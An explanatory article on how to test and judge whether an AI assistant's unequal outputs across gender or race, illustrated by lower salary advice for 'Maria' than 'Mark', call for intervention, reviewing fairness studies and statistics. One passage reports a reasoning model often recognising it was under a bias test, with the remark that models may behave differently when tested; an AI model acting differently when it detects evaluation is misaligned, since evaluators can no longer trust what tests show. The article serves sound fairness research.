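# Deciding When an AI Model's Unequal Outputs Call for Intervention

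## What unequal outputs are and what harm they can do

Companies build AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by training a large language model to predict the next word in very large collections of text, then training it further on people's ratings of its replies. These replies can vary with the sex, race, language, disability or politics of the person asking, or of someone the request is about. Some of this variation is due to chance, and some is appropriate to the request, as when the safe dose of a drug differs in pregnancy. But variation can also leave one group with worse advice or a demeaning portrayal, and then someone has to decide whether to change the system.

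Suppose a user asks an assistant what figure to name when requesting a pay rise, and for a few arguments to support it. The assistant tends to suggest a lower figure when the user's name is Maria than when it is Mark, although the job, experience and city are identical. This can happen even if Maria never says she is a woman, because her name may appear at the end of a draft email or the assistant may have kept it from an earlier chat. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, points out that ChatGPT can store a name that a user mentions and that the chatbot Pi asks every user for one.

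Current models behave in much this way. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent 80,000 queries to four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, changing only first names and pronouns. All four recommended lower salary targets for women, by $1,594 to $15,915 depending on the model. Asked to rank 25 terms to negotiate, the models put remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men. The imagined users were negotiating a job offer rather than asking for a rise, so the dollar amounts do not apply to Maria's case, though the direction of the gap probably does.

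### Disparity and the senses of "bias"

The gap between Maria's figure and Mark's is a disparity, or skew, which means a systematic difference between groups in a model's outputs. The term doesn't imply fault, but it does imply a comparison standard, the pattern of outputs from which the difference is measured. That standard might be equal treatment, equal accuracy or each group's true share of the population, and the choice can change whether outputs count as skewed. If an assistant writes a hundred stories about nurses and ninety of the nurses are women, the stories are heavily skewed by a standard of equal numbers, but they match the population exactly in a country where nine in ten nurses are women.

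Most people would call Maria's lower figure "bias", and researchers usually do too, often without explaining what they mean. In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems and found that 155 gave no working definition of the word. The word originally meant a slant, and entered English through the game of bowls, where it referred to the uneven weighting that makes a ball curve. In statistics it came to mean the difference between an estimator's average value and the true value. In everyday speech it means a leaning for or against someone, often from a preconceived opinion. In its moral sense, it also implies that the biased party treats people unfairly.

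In the pay example, the assistant's answers can be biased in one sense but not the other. If women in Maria's occupation earn less than men on average, and the assistant predicts both averages correctly, its figures have no statistical bias. They may still be morally biased as advice on what to ask for, because they pass an existing gap on to the next person who asks. If the assistant instead relies on old salary data and quotes everyone a figure a tenth below the market, its answers are statistically biased without any disparity between women and men.

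In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on language technology and found "racial bias" used for quite different things, including unpleasant associations with African American names and the over-flagging of African American English as offensive. They argue that calling a system's behaviour biased is a normative claim, and that whoever makes it should say what is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. An evaluator can use a neutral word such as "disparity" to report a measurement while those questions are still open.

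### Bias as a broken symmetry

A coin that lands heads more often than tails is biased, but its bias involves no wrongdoing. The philosopher Thomas Kelly used such cases to argue that bias involves breaking a symmetry, and Waters and Honenberger (2024) apply the idea to AI in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*. They define bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". They prefer this to defining bias as any departure from any standard, which would make every crime a bias. They sort most of what people call AI bias into three types.

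Error bias breaks the symmetry between a representation and the thing it represents. An assistant that regularly understates what nurses in Denver earn has an error bias, no matter who asks. Unequal treatment breaks the symmetry between people in different groups, and the lower figure for Maria is an example. Process bias is a gap between how a system arrives at its output and some ideal way of doing so. A good career adviser, for instance, works from what the client has said. The models that Born and colleagues tested ranked parental leave higher for women, although the prompts didn't mention children or family plans. The models therefore departed from that ideal, even if many women would have welcomed the suggestion.

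One case can involve more than one type. Maria's figure is unequal treatment, it probably involves a process bias, and if it falls below the market rate, it is also an error. Telling the types apart is still useful because a repair aimed at one may leave the others in place. For example, fresh salary data would correct the error without closing the gap between Maria and Mark. Waters and Honenberger wonder whether unequal treatment, of data points if not of people, underlies all bias. They keep the three types anyway because they see distorting a picture, distributing resources unevenly and reasoning inconsistently as different failings.

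A broken symmetry is not necessarily unfair. A hospital that gives more care to patients at higher risk treats people unequally, and should. Treating everyone alike can also make a system worse, as in Waters and Honenberger's example of a financial questionnaire that asks US citizens about their green card status. The hardest part of applying the definition is therefore deciding what is "contextually relevant". The definition helps people who disagree about Maria's case see that they disagree about whether women and men should get the same advice on pay, but it does not settle that question.

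### Three kinds of harm

To explain what is wrong with a disparity, one has to say how it harms people. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) sorts the harms described in 172 articles and frameworks into five groups. Three of these bear most directly on unequal outputs.

Allocative harm is the wrongful denial of resources or opportunities to a group. Shelby and colleagues divide it into lost opportunity, such as housing advertisements not being shown to people of some races, and economic loss. In the pay example, the assistant allocates nothing because the employer sets the salary. Maria loses money only if she uses the lower figure and her employer would have agreed to more. Born and colleagues showed that the advice is unequal but did not observe how people use it, so their results don't establish whether anyone loses money.

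Representational harm is the stereotyping, demeaning or erasure of a group. A search engine demeans people with Black-identifying names if it shows advertisements mentioning arrest more often beside those names, and it erases people searching for lesbian weddings if it shows them pictures of straight couples. An assistant that steers women towards childcare and men towards company shares repeats a stereotype about who earns and who looks after the family. Blodgett and colleagues argue that such harm matters in its own right. They found that researchers often justified work on stereotypes by citing effects on hiring that nobody had measured. Of the papers they surveyed, 30 gave allocative harm as a motive, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it.

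Quality-of-service harm arises when a system works less well for one group. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) turned real writing requests by Chinese-speaking users into English versions of varying fluency, and gave a sample of 5,000 to 34 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models. The models mostly did not copy spelling mistakes into their replies, but requests with weak vocabulary and organisation tended to get replies with the same weaknesses. Each one-point rise in an aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, raised the reply's overall quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. These effects are small, but a less fluent writer will often be weak in several aspects at once. The scores came from a language model and agreed only moderately with those of human raters.

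*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) observes that harms of this kind can lead to the others. If a job applicant's less fluent request produces a weaker cover letter, the applicant has received worse service and may lose an interview because of it. Maria's case might fall under all three headings if the lower figure is also worse advice.

Researchers disagree on how to classify these harms. Ghosh and Wilson follow a scheme that counts unequal quality of service as a representational harm, while Shelby and colleagues treat it as a separate category. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) reports no consensus on a full list of harms. More importantly, it argues that whoever measures a harm should justify the threshold at which it becomes large enough to be a problem in the setting at hand.

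### Who is affected and who is responsible

Maria both uses the assistant and is affected by its advice. Unequal advice to her is an issue of first-person fairness, which Eloundou and colleagues define as fairness towards the user in the chat. If her manager asked the same assistant how large a rise to offer her, the issue would be third-person fairness, towards people whom a user asks the model to judge. Most earlier work on fairness in algorithms concerned third parties, such as defendants awaiting sentence or loan applicants. First-person fairness matters more with assistants, because people may use them more to write their own CVs than to screen other people's.

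The same request can come from either side of a negotiation. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024) asked four versions of ChatGPT, all now old, for an opening salary offer, sometimes as the new employee and sometimes as the employer. Switching between these roles changed the figure more than changing the employee's gender did. A conversation can also belong to more than one category. When a user writes a reference letter for a colleague, an example from Eloundou and colleagues, the quality of the help affects the user and the wording affects the colleague.

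Responsibility is also divided between the provider, the company that makes a model available, and the deployer, the organisation that builds it into a product or process, such as a recruitment firm that offers a negotiation coach. The EU's AI Act, whose definitions the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, defines these roles a little differently. A provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and brings it to market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The recruitment firm could therefore legally be a provider if it sells the coach under its own brand. Maria is neither a provider nor a deployer when she asks at home about her own pay, because her use is personal.

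### Why an assistant is harder to judge than a classifier

A bank's loan model is comparatively easy to examine because it has one task, its answer is yes or no, and the bank later learns which borrowers repaid. An auditor can count approvals and mistakes in each group. These counts are clearly defined, even though people disagree about which of them should be equal.

An assistant's reply to Maria, several paragraphs long, may differ from its reply to Mark in the salary figure, the tone, the arguments and their order, and the evaluator has to choose which of these to compare. Eloundou and colleagues note that a common fairness test, which checks whether groups receive a given decision at equal rates, is meaningless when the model makes no decision. Often there is also no correct answer to check the replies against. As Geiger and colleagues stress, how much salary to ask for depends partly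 on how aggressive to be, which can't be determined from salary data.

The provider also does not know in advance what people will use the assistant for. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that a general-purpose model therefore cannot be made fair across all its uses. A lender should ignore an applicant's gender, but a doctor may need to know a patient's sex, and a person drafting an email about a dispute at work may need the model to understand that gender is part of it. Removing the information to suit the lender would make the model less useful to the others. A provider cannot simply keep it out anyway, because models infer such traits from the way people write. The paper cites Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 diversified the people in its pictures even when the request named a historical setting in which nearly everyone was a white man. The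 argument is conceptual, not a mathematical proof, and it applies to certifying a model as fair in general. It is still possible to judge a particular disparity in a particular use, and the paper recommends this kind of evaluation.

Replies also change from one run to the next, even when the prompt and the name stay the same. Eloundou and colleagues asked ChatGPT for projects in "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. How often each meaning appeared varied with the user's name, but the difference disappeared when they replaced "5" in the request with "some". A single pair of replies therefore proves very little. For this reason, *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) put each of its salary questions to the models 30 times.

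Users can't easily notice any of this. An employer can compare the offers it makes to women and men, but Maria sees only the advice she receives, which looks sensible. Born and colleagues point out that without an audit like theirs, she cannot find out what advice Mark would have received.

Before anyone changes how the assistant answers Maria, they need to know whether the gap is real or an accident of a few runs. If it is real, they need to consider whether the purpose of the request justifies it, and how the lower figure affects Maria and everyone else who asks for similar help. Someone must also have the standing to judge whether the gap is acceptable, and it is far from obvious whether that should be the provider, the deployer, a regulator or the users. If the gap is unacceptable, they must decide what to do about it, with options ranging from adding a line of warning to withdrawing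 the model.

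## Testing whether a disparity is real

An evaluator can check whether an assistant gives Maria a lower figure because of her name by sending the same request with the name Mark and comparing the answers. This is a counterfactual test, which changes only a marker of group membership in the prompt. Social scientists have long used the same method. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious applications for thousands of jobs. Applications with white-sounding names such as Emily or Greg drew 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names such as Lakisha or Jamal.

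An employer either calls an applicant back or doesn't, but an assistant's answers are long and vary from run to run. A test of an assistant therefore needs a way to compare long answers and to separate the effect of the name from this ordinary variation.

### How OpenAI ran the test

Eloundou and colleagues dealt with both problems in OpenAI's study of first-person fairness, released in 2024 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They took requests that ChatGPT Plus subscribers had written in English in late 2023 and the first days of 2024, and removed personal details. A language model sorted about 11.4 million requests into nine domains, such as employment and travel, and 66 narrower tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. Only 30% of the requests fitted one of these tasks. The researchers kept at most 20,000 prompts per task, plus a random sample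 of 100,000 from all requests, which left 1.1 million different private prompts. They used only the first message of each conversation, because a different first reply from the assistant might have changed what the user wrote next.

They then attached a name to each prompt, either in ChatGPT's memory, where the chatbot stores facts about a user, or in the "custom instructions" that users can write about themselves, as in "My name is Ashley". For gender, they used 30 names from US Social Security records. For race, they used 320 names typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic and White women and men, and made comparisons only within the same gender. For each prompt, they drew two names at random from each group and generated an answer for each name, which gave four comparisons between any two groups.

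The language-model grader, GPT-4o, saw the request and two answers, but not which group had received which answer. It had to choose one of three options: giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, the reverse would be, or neither would. In an earlier version, the researchers had included the group labels, and the grader called nearly every difference a harmful stereotype. When they swapped the labels on the same two answers, it often found a harmful stereotype again, though both judgments couldn't be right. Hiding the labels reduced the problem. The researchers also had the grader judge each pair in both orders, because the order of the answers can influence the grade.

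From these labels the researchers calculated a net stereotype rate for groups A and B:

H(A,B) = H_F(A,B) − H_R(A,B)

The forward rate, H_F, is the probability that a random pair of answers, one for each group, fits the stereotype. The reverse rate, H_R, is the probability that the pair would fit the stereotype if the two answers were swapped. Both rates are averages over all prompts.

The subtraction removes differences that arise by chance. For the ambiguous "ECE" request, suppose half the answers propose education projects and half propose engineering projects, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of the pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter, the woman will get engineering and the man education. The net rate is 25% minus 25%, or zero, as it should be when the name has no effect.

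A model's net rate can also be zero when names do affect its outputs. If it follows the stereotype on some prompts and reverses it on others, the two effects can cancel out. Reporting the rate for each task makes this less likely. In the study's results for GPT-4o mini, reverse pairs were only about a tenth as common as forward pairs across the 66 tasks, so little could cancel out.

### Searching for unexpected differences

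A grader that looks for harmful stereotypes will overlook a difference that doesn't match one. Eloundou and colleagues therefore also designed a Bias Enumeration Algorithm, which searches for any consistent difference between the answers to two groups. It has four steps:

1. Brainstorming. The grader receives seven prompts at a time, each with a pair of answers labelled as if they came from two different chatbots. It lists differences that recur, in at most six words each.
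2. Consolidation. The grader rewrites the differences as questions, such as "Which response uses simpler language?", and merges those that overlap.
3. Labelling. For every pair of answers, the grader says which one better fits each question.
4. Selection. The researchers keep the features on which the groups differ by more than chance would explain, after correcting for the number of features tested.

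The remaining features are then rated for harmfulness. For GPT-4o mini, the grader judged the response to the female name to be in simpler language 52.1% of the time, when 50% would mean no difference. When users asked for a story, the grader judged the female name's version to use female pronouns for the main character more often 52.7% of the time. With so many prompts, even a difference of less than one percentage point can be statistically significant, though human readers might not notice it.

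### What the study found

Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences in answer quality, such as accuracy or clarity, between women and men or between racial groups. On random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks, especially story writing, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. Every other model stayed below 1% on every task. An average over all chats would have hidden the problem with stories, which is a good reason to report tasks separately.

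The rates also depended on how the model received the name. They were roughly twice as high when the name was in ChatGPT's memory as when it was in the custom instructions, although tasks with high rates under one method also had high rates under the other. An evaluator testing pay advice should therefore supply the name the way the assistant would receive it in real use.

Racial stereotypes were generally rarer than gender stereotypes, although models did tend to recommend Asian restaurants to users with Asian-sounding names. The low rates for race are weaker evidence, because the grader agreed with people less about race than about gender. The researchers asked a diverse group of online workers to rate samples of answer pairs, including 50 pairs for gender, and calculated the correlation between the grader's scores and the workers' average, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.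 The correlation was 0.86 for gender, 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and White names, 0.67 for Black and White names, and only 0.34 for Hispanic and White names. Using a grader from another company generally did not help, although Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.69 for Hispanic and White names.

The study covered six models that are now old, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, so its rates are weak evidence about the assistants people use today, although OpenAI has also used the metric in system cards for newer models. The method is still a useful template for testing pay advice.

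### Is the gap larger than chance?

Suppose an evaluator collects 10,000 different requests for advice on a pay rise and generates two answers to each, one for a woman's name and one for a man's. A grader rates 3.0% of the pairs as differing in the stereotyped direction, with a clearly lower figure for the woman, 2.2% as differing in the opposite direction, and the remaining 94.8% as having no meaningful difference. The net rate is 0.8 percentage points.

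These numbers are invented, but the calculation is the same for real ones. The standard error tells the evaluator how much the net rate would typically vary if they repeated the whole test with new requests. With a forward rate f, a reverse rate r and n pairs, it is

√[(f + r − (f − r)²) / n] = √[(0.030 + 0.022 − 0.008²) / 10,000] ≈ 0.0023

or about 0.23 points. Dividing the net rate by the standard error gives z, which here is about 3.5. If names had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about once in 2,000 tests. The 95% confidence interval, which runs 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, is about 0.35 to 1.25 points. The gap is therefore very unlikely to be an accident, but its size is uncertain by a factor of more than three.

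McNemar's test, a standard test for paired data, uses only the pairs that differ. Of these 520 pairs, 300 go against the woman and 220 against the man. The test calculates how often a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven, and it leads to the same conclusion.

The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, so the evaluator needs 10,000 different requests. If they sent 100 requests 100 times each, they would learn a lot about those requests but much less about pay advice in general, and the formula would understate the uncertainty.

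An evaluator who runs many tests also has to allow for false alarms. By convention, researchers call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. If an assistant treats women and men identically on all 66 of OpenAI's tasks, an evaluator who applies this threshold to each task should still expect about three significant gaps. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.076% for 66 tasks. The probability for the pay gap is about 0.045%, so the gap remains significant after the correction.

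The result passes the corrected threshold only narrowly, though. If the true gap is 0.8 points, a second test of the same size would pass only a little more than half of the time, so failure to repeat the result would be weak evidence that the first one was wrong. The evaluator would need about 14,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of passing.

With only 1,000 pairs and the same percentages, the evaluator would have found 30 stereotyped pairs and 22 reversed ones. The standard error would have been 0.72 points, z would have been 1.1, and the interval would have run from about −0.6 to 2.2. The test would have missed the gap, but reporting that the assistant shows no bias would be a mistake, because the interval includes gaps more than twice as large as the real one.

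The number of tests matters for published results too. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) asked ten models to imagine who had written a series of childish sentences, such as one about a favourite doll or a Superman figure. The models sometimes went against the stereotype, and five did so at significantly different rates for feminine and masculine sentences. Dividing the usual 5% threshold by ten, to allow for one test per model, leaves only Mistral Small 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with a significant difference. Mistral's model attributed masculine sentences to girls more often than feminine sentences to boys, and Google's did the reverse, so the finding that models disagree survives the correction.

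### Significance is not size

A statistically significant result means that a gap probably exists, but it doesn't show whether the gap is large. A rule from US employment law illustrates how different these two questions can be.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that it also covers hiring requirements that look neutral but disproportionately exclude one group, unless they are related to the job. Federal agencies then needed a practical way to decide which differences deserved attention, and the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures contain one, the four-fifths rule. *The Big Ten*, an overview of employment regulation by the law firm Constangy, dates the guidelines to 1978. Under the rule, agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence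 of adverse impact. The employer can still defend the procedure by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency had sent the proposal to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the government's regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and the EEOC said the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. An evaluator can still use the four-fifths ratio as a rough measure of a disparity's size even if the guidelines are rescinded.

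Suppose an employer selects 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women. The selection rates are 60% and 45%, and their ratio is 0.75, so the procedure fails the four-fifths rule. But the z-score for the difference is only about 0.95, which means chance alone would produce a gap at least this large roughly a third of the time. Selecting one more woman would have been enough to pass the rule. Suppose instead that a large platform selects 50% of 100,000 men and 49% of 100,000 women. The ratio is 0.98, which passes, but the z-score is about 4.5, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large less than once in 100,000 tests.

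| Selected | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | z | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 men, 9 of 20 women | 0.75 | fails | 0.95 | no |
| 50,000 of 100,000 men, 49,000 of 100,000 women | 0.98 | passes | 4.5 | yes |

In the small case, it makes sense to collect more data. In the large case, the gap is real, and someone has to decide whether selecting 1,000 fewer women is a serious matter. The guidelines allow agencies to discount a large difference that rests on small numbers, and to act on a smaller difference that is both statistically and practically significant.

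The ratio also depends on whether the evaluator counts acceptances or rejections. If a procedure accepts 99% of men and 90% of women, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.91 and the procedure passes, but it rejects women at ten times the rate of men. The rule also doesn't fit pay advice very well, because an assistant that suggests $76,000 to Maria and $80,000 to Mark hasn't selected anyone. The evaluator should report that gap in dollars, with an uncertainty interval, and leave open whether it is justified.

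### When a swap changes more than one thing

A counterfactual test shows that something about the swap changed the answer, but a swap often changes more than the evaluator intended. "Maria" and "Mark" differ in gender, but to an American reader Maria may also suggest a Hispanic background. Names can also suggest a religion or an age, and models have learned these associations to varying degrees. An evaluator who used only these two names could not tell which association changed the answer. They need many names for each gender, and the two groups of names should be similar in everything else.

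A name swap can also miss differences that affect real users, because it keeps the wording of the request fixed, while people in different groups write differently and ask about different things. It would not detect the fluency effects that Zhou and colleagues measured, since both versions of each request would be equally fluent. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge this limit, along with their reliance on English prompts, mostly American name statistics, two genders and four racial groups.

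Swaps become harder to interpret when a request involves two people. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 scenarios in which a user describes their own bad behaviour and asks for an opinion. Language models wrote the scenarios with placeholders instead of people, and other models checked them for hints of gender before the researchers inserted a man or a woman. The researchers then gave both versions to ten models, and a grader measured how punitive or sympathetic the answers were.

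In scenarios about couples, all ten models placed full blame on male wrongdoers more often than on female ones, by an average of 23 percentage points. But the female version of each prompt described a woman who wronged her boyfriend, and the male version described a man who wronged his girlfriend, so the swap changed the gender of both the wrongdoer and the person wronged. The models might judge men more severely, or they might judge anyone more severely for wronging a woman, and comparing these two versions can't show which.

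GAMA-Bench also includes scenarios set in public or at work, which vary the wrongdoer's gender and leave the other person's unstated. In these, the gap in full blame shrank to about 6 points. The gap in how serious the answers made the behaviour sound, which was 0.40 points on a five-point scale for couples, almost disappeared. This is consistent with the victim's gender causing much of the effect among couples, but doesn't prove it, because the public scenarios also involve different kinds of behaviour. Si and colleagues suggest that quarrels between strangers give a model less material for sympathetic explanations.

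In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) later used a design that can distinguish the two explanations. They took 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a quarrel, and rewrote each post in four versions, varying the gender of the poster and the other party. They then asked four models for a verdict and applied McNemar's test to the pairs. Gender changed only 5% to 19% of the verdicts, but most of the changes favoured women.

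The other party's gender had a much larger effect than the poster's. Making the poster a woman instead of a man lowered the odds of blame by 9% to 52%, depending on the model, while making the other party a woman multiplied the odds by 2.7 to 9.2. Comparing a man who wrongs a woman with a woman who wrongs a man, as GAMA-Bench does for couples, would combine these effects. On the log-odds scale that Sharma and colleagues' statistical model uses, the other party's gender would account for roughly three quarters to nine tenths of the combined effect.

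Changing one partner's gender in this design also turns a heterosexual couple into a same-sex couple, or the reverse, and a model might react to that. If it did, the effect of one partner's gender would depend on the other's. Sharma and colleagues tested for this interaction and found no significant one in any model. In a check of 50 rewritten posts, the other party's intended gender was always clear, but the poster's was clear in only 92%. This would make the effect of the poster's gender look somewhat smaller than it is, but not by enough to explain the difference.

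These results don't transfer directly to GAMA-Bench, which used other models and scenarios, but they show why it was premature to conclude that the model is harsher on men. This matters for fixing the gap, because instructing a model to treat male and female wrongdoers alike might leave most of it in place.

Replacing "I" with "she" changes a sentence's grammatical person as well as its gender. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments across LLMs* (2026) uses 26 variants of each of 550 sentences, systematically varying person, number and gender so that researchers can estimate their effects separately.

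### Results that depend on the wording

Bolzoni and Capraro's study also shows that a disparity can depend on a single word. They asked the same ten models to rate, from 1 to 7, whether it is acceptable to abuse or torture a man or a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave average ratings of 7.00 for abusing a man and 1.48 for abusing a woman, but 7.00 for torturing either. Mistral Small 4 had a significant gap for torture and none for abuse.

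The researchers asked each model each question up to 50 times, so the gap in Claude's answers about abuse is highly statistically significant (z would be about 35). The repetitions show that Claude reliably answers this sentence in this way, but not how it would answer a differently worded question about violence, because all 50 answers came from the same wording.

Three other models showed no gap on any version. Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot answered 1 every time, and DeepSeek V4-Flash always answered 7. These models may treat women and men equally, or the question may have been too extreme to reveal a difference. If a model's only answer is an end point of the scale, the evaluator needs a milder question before drawing any conclusion.

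*Beyond the Binary* (Huang, Shamim and colleagues, 2026), a study of insurance claims, examined six models and found that the usual audit, which compares men and women using one version of the prompt, leads to misleading conclusions about bias. To guard against this, an evaluator can write many versions of each question and treat the variation between them as part of the uncertainty. For Maria's question, these could include an email draft, a short query and a long account of her job. If the gap appears in only one version, the evaluator should say so and not describe it as a general tendency of the assistant.

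### Equal answers from unequal processing

The tests so far have compared outputs. A model could also arrive at equal outputs in a stereotyped way, which would be a process bias without a disparity.

In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026) adapted the Implicit Association Test from psychology. In the human version, people sort words and faces as quickly as they can, and they tend to take longer when the categories go against a familiar association. Reasoning models don't have reaction times in this sense, so Lee and Lai counted the tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, in the intermediate steps the models write before answering.

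Researchers told a model to sort men's names under "career" and women's under "family" in one condition, and to do the reverse in the other. Then they gave it a name such as Steve. The model only had to follow the instruction. Yet across ten such tests, covering gender, race, age and other topics, OpenAI's o3-mini used on average 53% more reasoning tokens when the instruction went against the usual association. DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models showed the same pattern in most of the tests, though the effects were sometimes much smaller.

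The higher token count isn't enough to call the models prejudiced, because they also used more tokens when they had to pair insects with pleasant words and flowers with unpleasant ones. The count therefore seems to measure how unusual an instruction is compared with what the model has learned, and a social stereotype is only one thing that can make an instruction unusual. A longer chain of reasoning also doesn't harm anyone by itself. Lee and Lai suggest that it might reduce the quality of reasoning on harder problems that run against a stereotype, but they leave this to future work.

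Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern in all the gender and race tests, using more tokens when the instruction matched the stereotype. Its reasoning often included discussion of whether the task was related to bias, and "IAT", short for Implicit Association Test, appeared there 1,672 times. This is a problem for any test of fairness, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with an ordinary user. Evaluators can reduce the risk by using realistic requests, as OpenAI did.

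Other research does connect hidden associations with decisions. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found systematic associations in all ten models tested, and the models with stronger associations made more discriminatory choices in medical tasks. Additional reasoning did not significantly reduce the associations, but *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) reports that reasoning does reduce them in some cases. For pay advice, an association test could help explain a gap or suggest where to look for one, but it can't replace a comparison of the advice itself, which is what Maria receives.

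### Four steps of valid measurement

A test can be statistically sound and still measure the wrong thing. To guard against this, social scientists divide measurement into four steps: defining the concept precisely, building an instrument to measure it, applying the instrument, and checking whether the results mean what they appear to mean.

A definition of gender bias in pay advice has to specify which differences count as bias, because an assistant could suggest the same pay figures to men and women and still steer women towards parental leave. It also has to specify what would count as equal treatment.

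Building the instrument means turning the definition into prompts, names, grader instructions and a formula. OpenAI told its grader to ignore minor differences, which makes sense for stories and cover letters. But if an assistant always suggested $79,200 to women and $80,000 to men, a grader looking at one pair at a time might dismiss every difference as minor, and the net stereotype rate would then be zero even after 10,000 pairs. Averaging the figures would reveal the gap. For pay advice, it is better to compare the figures directly and use the grader for the arguments and tone.

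Evaluators have to decide what to do with answers that don't fit the instrument, such as refusals. In Bolzoni and Capraro's study, Claude Fable 5 refused 16 of 50 times to rate the abuse of a woman, and never refused to rate the abuse of a man. The researchers treated the refusals as missing data, which is common practice, but a difference in refusals is itself a disparity. Lee and Lai also left refusals out of their main analysis. When they included the refusals, o3-mini's effects in the three race tests became larger, because 85% of its refusals came when the instruction went against the stereotype.

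The last step is to check the results against other evidence, such as human judgement or a second grader. Si and colleagues gave 200 pairs of answers to three annotators, who did not know the gender of the wrongdoer, and the grader matched their majority judgement 76% to 83% of the time. They also replaced the grader with a different model, and the direction of the gaps stayed the same in 97.5% of cases. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one grader, but it could still be wrong, because two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

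An evaluator can also check whether the test detects an expected difference. Eloundou and colleagues applied their test to four models before and after the last stage of training, which rewards preferred answers. They expected this stage to reduce stereotypes, and on the tasks they selected, the finished models' stereotype rates were about a fifth as high as the earlier versions'. For pay advice, the evaluator could instruct an assistant to quote women 2% less and check whether the test detects the gap. The evaluator could also collect requests that women and men in similar jobs have written in their own words, and compare the assistant's suggested figures. If the gap is much larger than in the name test, the way people write is probably contributing to it, or their jobs are less similar than they seem.

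## Deciding when groups should be answered differently

Suppose the tests confirm that an assistant suggests $76,000 to Maria and $80,000 to Mark. This counts against the assistant only if the two should have received the same figure, which a statistical test can't show. Whether they should have depends on the comparison standard, and the right standard depends on the purpose of the request. For example, an assistant may be right to recommend different doses of a drug to women and men. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, therefore sees the task as distinguishing biases that perpetuate injustice from those that serve something valuable, such as creativity or cultural specificity, rather than eliminating all bias.

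### What four standards require

The table shows what the four main candidates would require of an assistant that receives four different requests.

| Standard | Picture of a doctor | Historical scene | Medical advice that depends on sex | Pay advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for all | The user's sex or race doesn't affect who appears | Everyone who asks gets the same scene | Women and men get identical advice, which is wrong for some of them | Maria and Mark get the same figure |
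| Equal accuracy | Female and male doctors look equally realistic | Scenes from every culture are equally faithful | The advice is right equally often for women and men | The figure is equally close to what the employer would pay |
| True population share | Women appear as often as they do among real doctors | The people match those who were there | The advice reflects how common a condition is in each sex | The figures follow what women and men earn now |
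| Equal representation | Half of the doctors are women | Half of the people are women, whoever was there | A general guide gives both sexes equal space | Worked examples feature women and men equally often |

A standard about the shares of women and men applies to a set of pictures of doctors, not to a single picture. For illustrations in a report on the medical workforce, the true share makes sense. For a leaflet that encourages schoolchildren to consider medicine, equal numbers may be better, because the leaflet is about who could become a doctor. Anyone who chooses the true share must also choose which population to match. Anthis and colleagues describe the same problem with image searches for "CEO", where it is an open question whether the results should show women and men equally often or match the CEOs where the user lives.

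A historical picture usually has to show what an event looked like, so the relevant population is the people who were there. A director who wants unhistorical casting can say so in the request.

Medical advice has to be right for the person who asks, so identical advice will be wrong for some users whenever sex or pregnancy affects the answer. An assistant should consider how common a condition is among people like the user, but only as evidence about what is right for that user.

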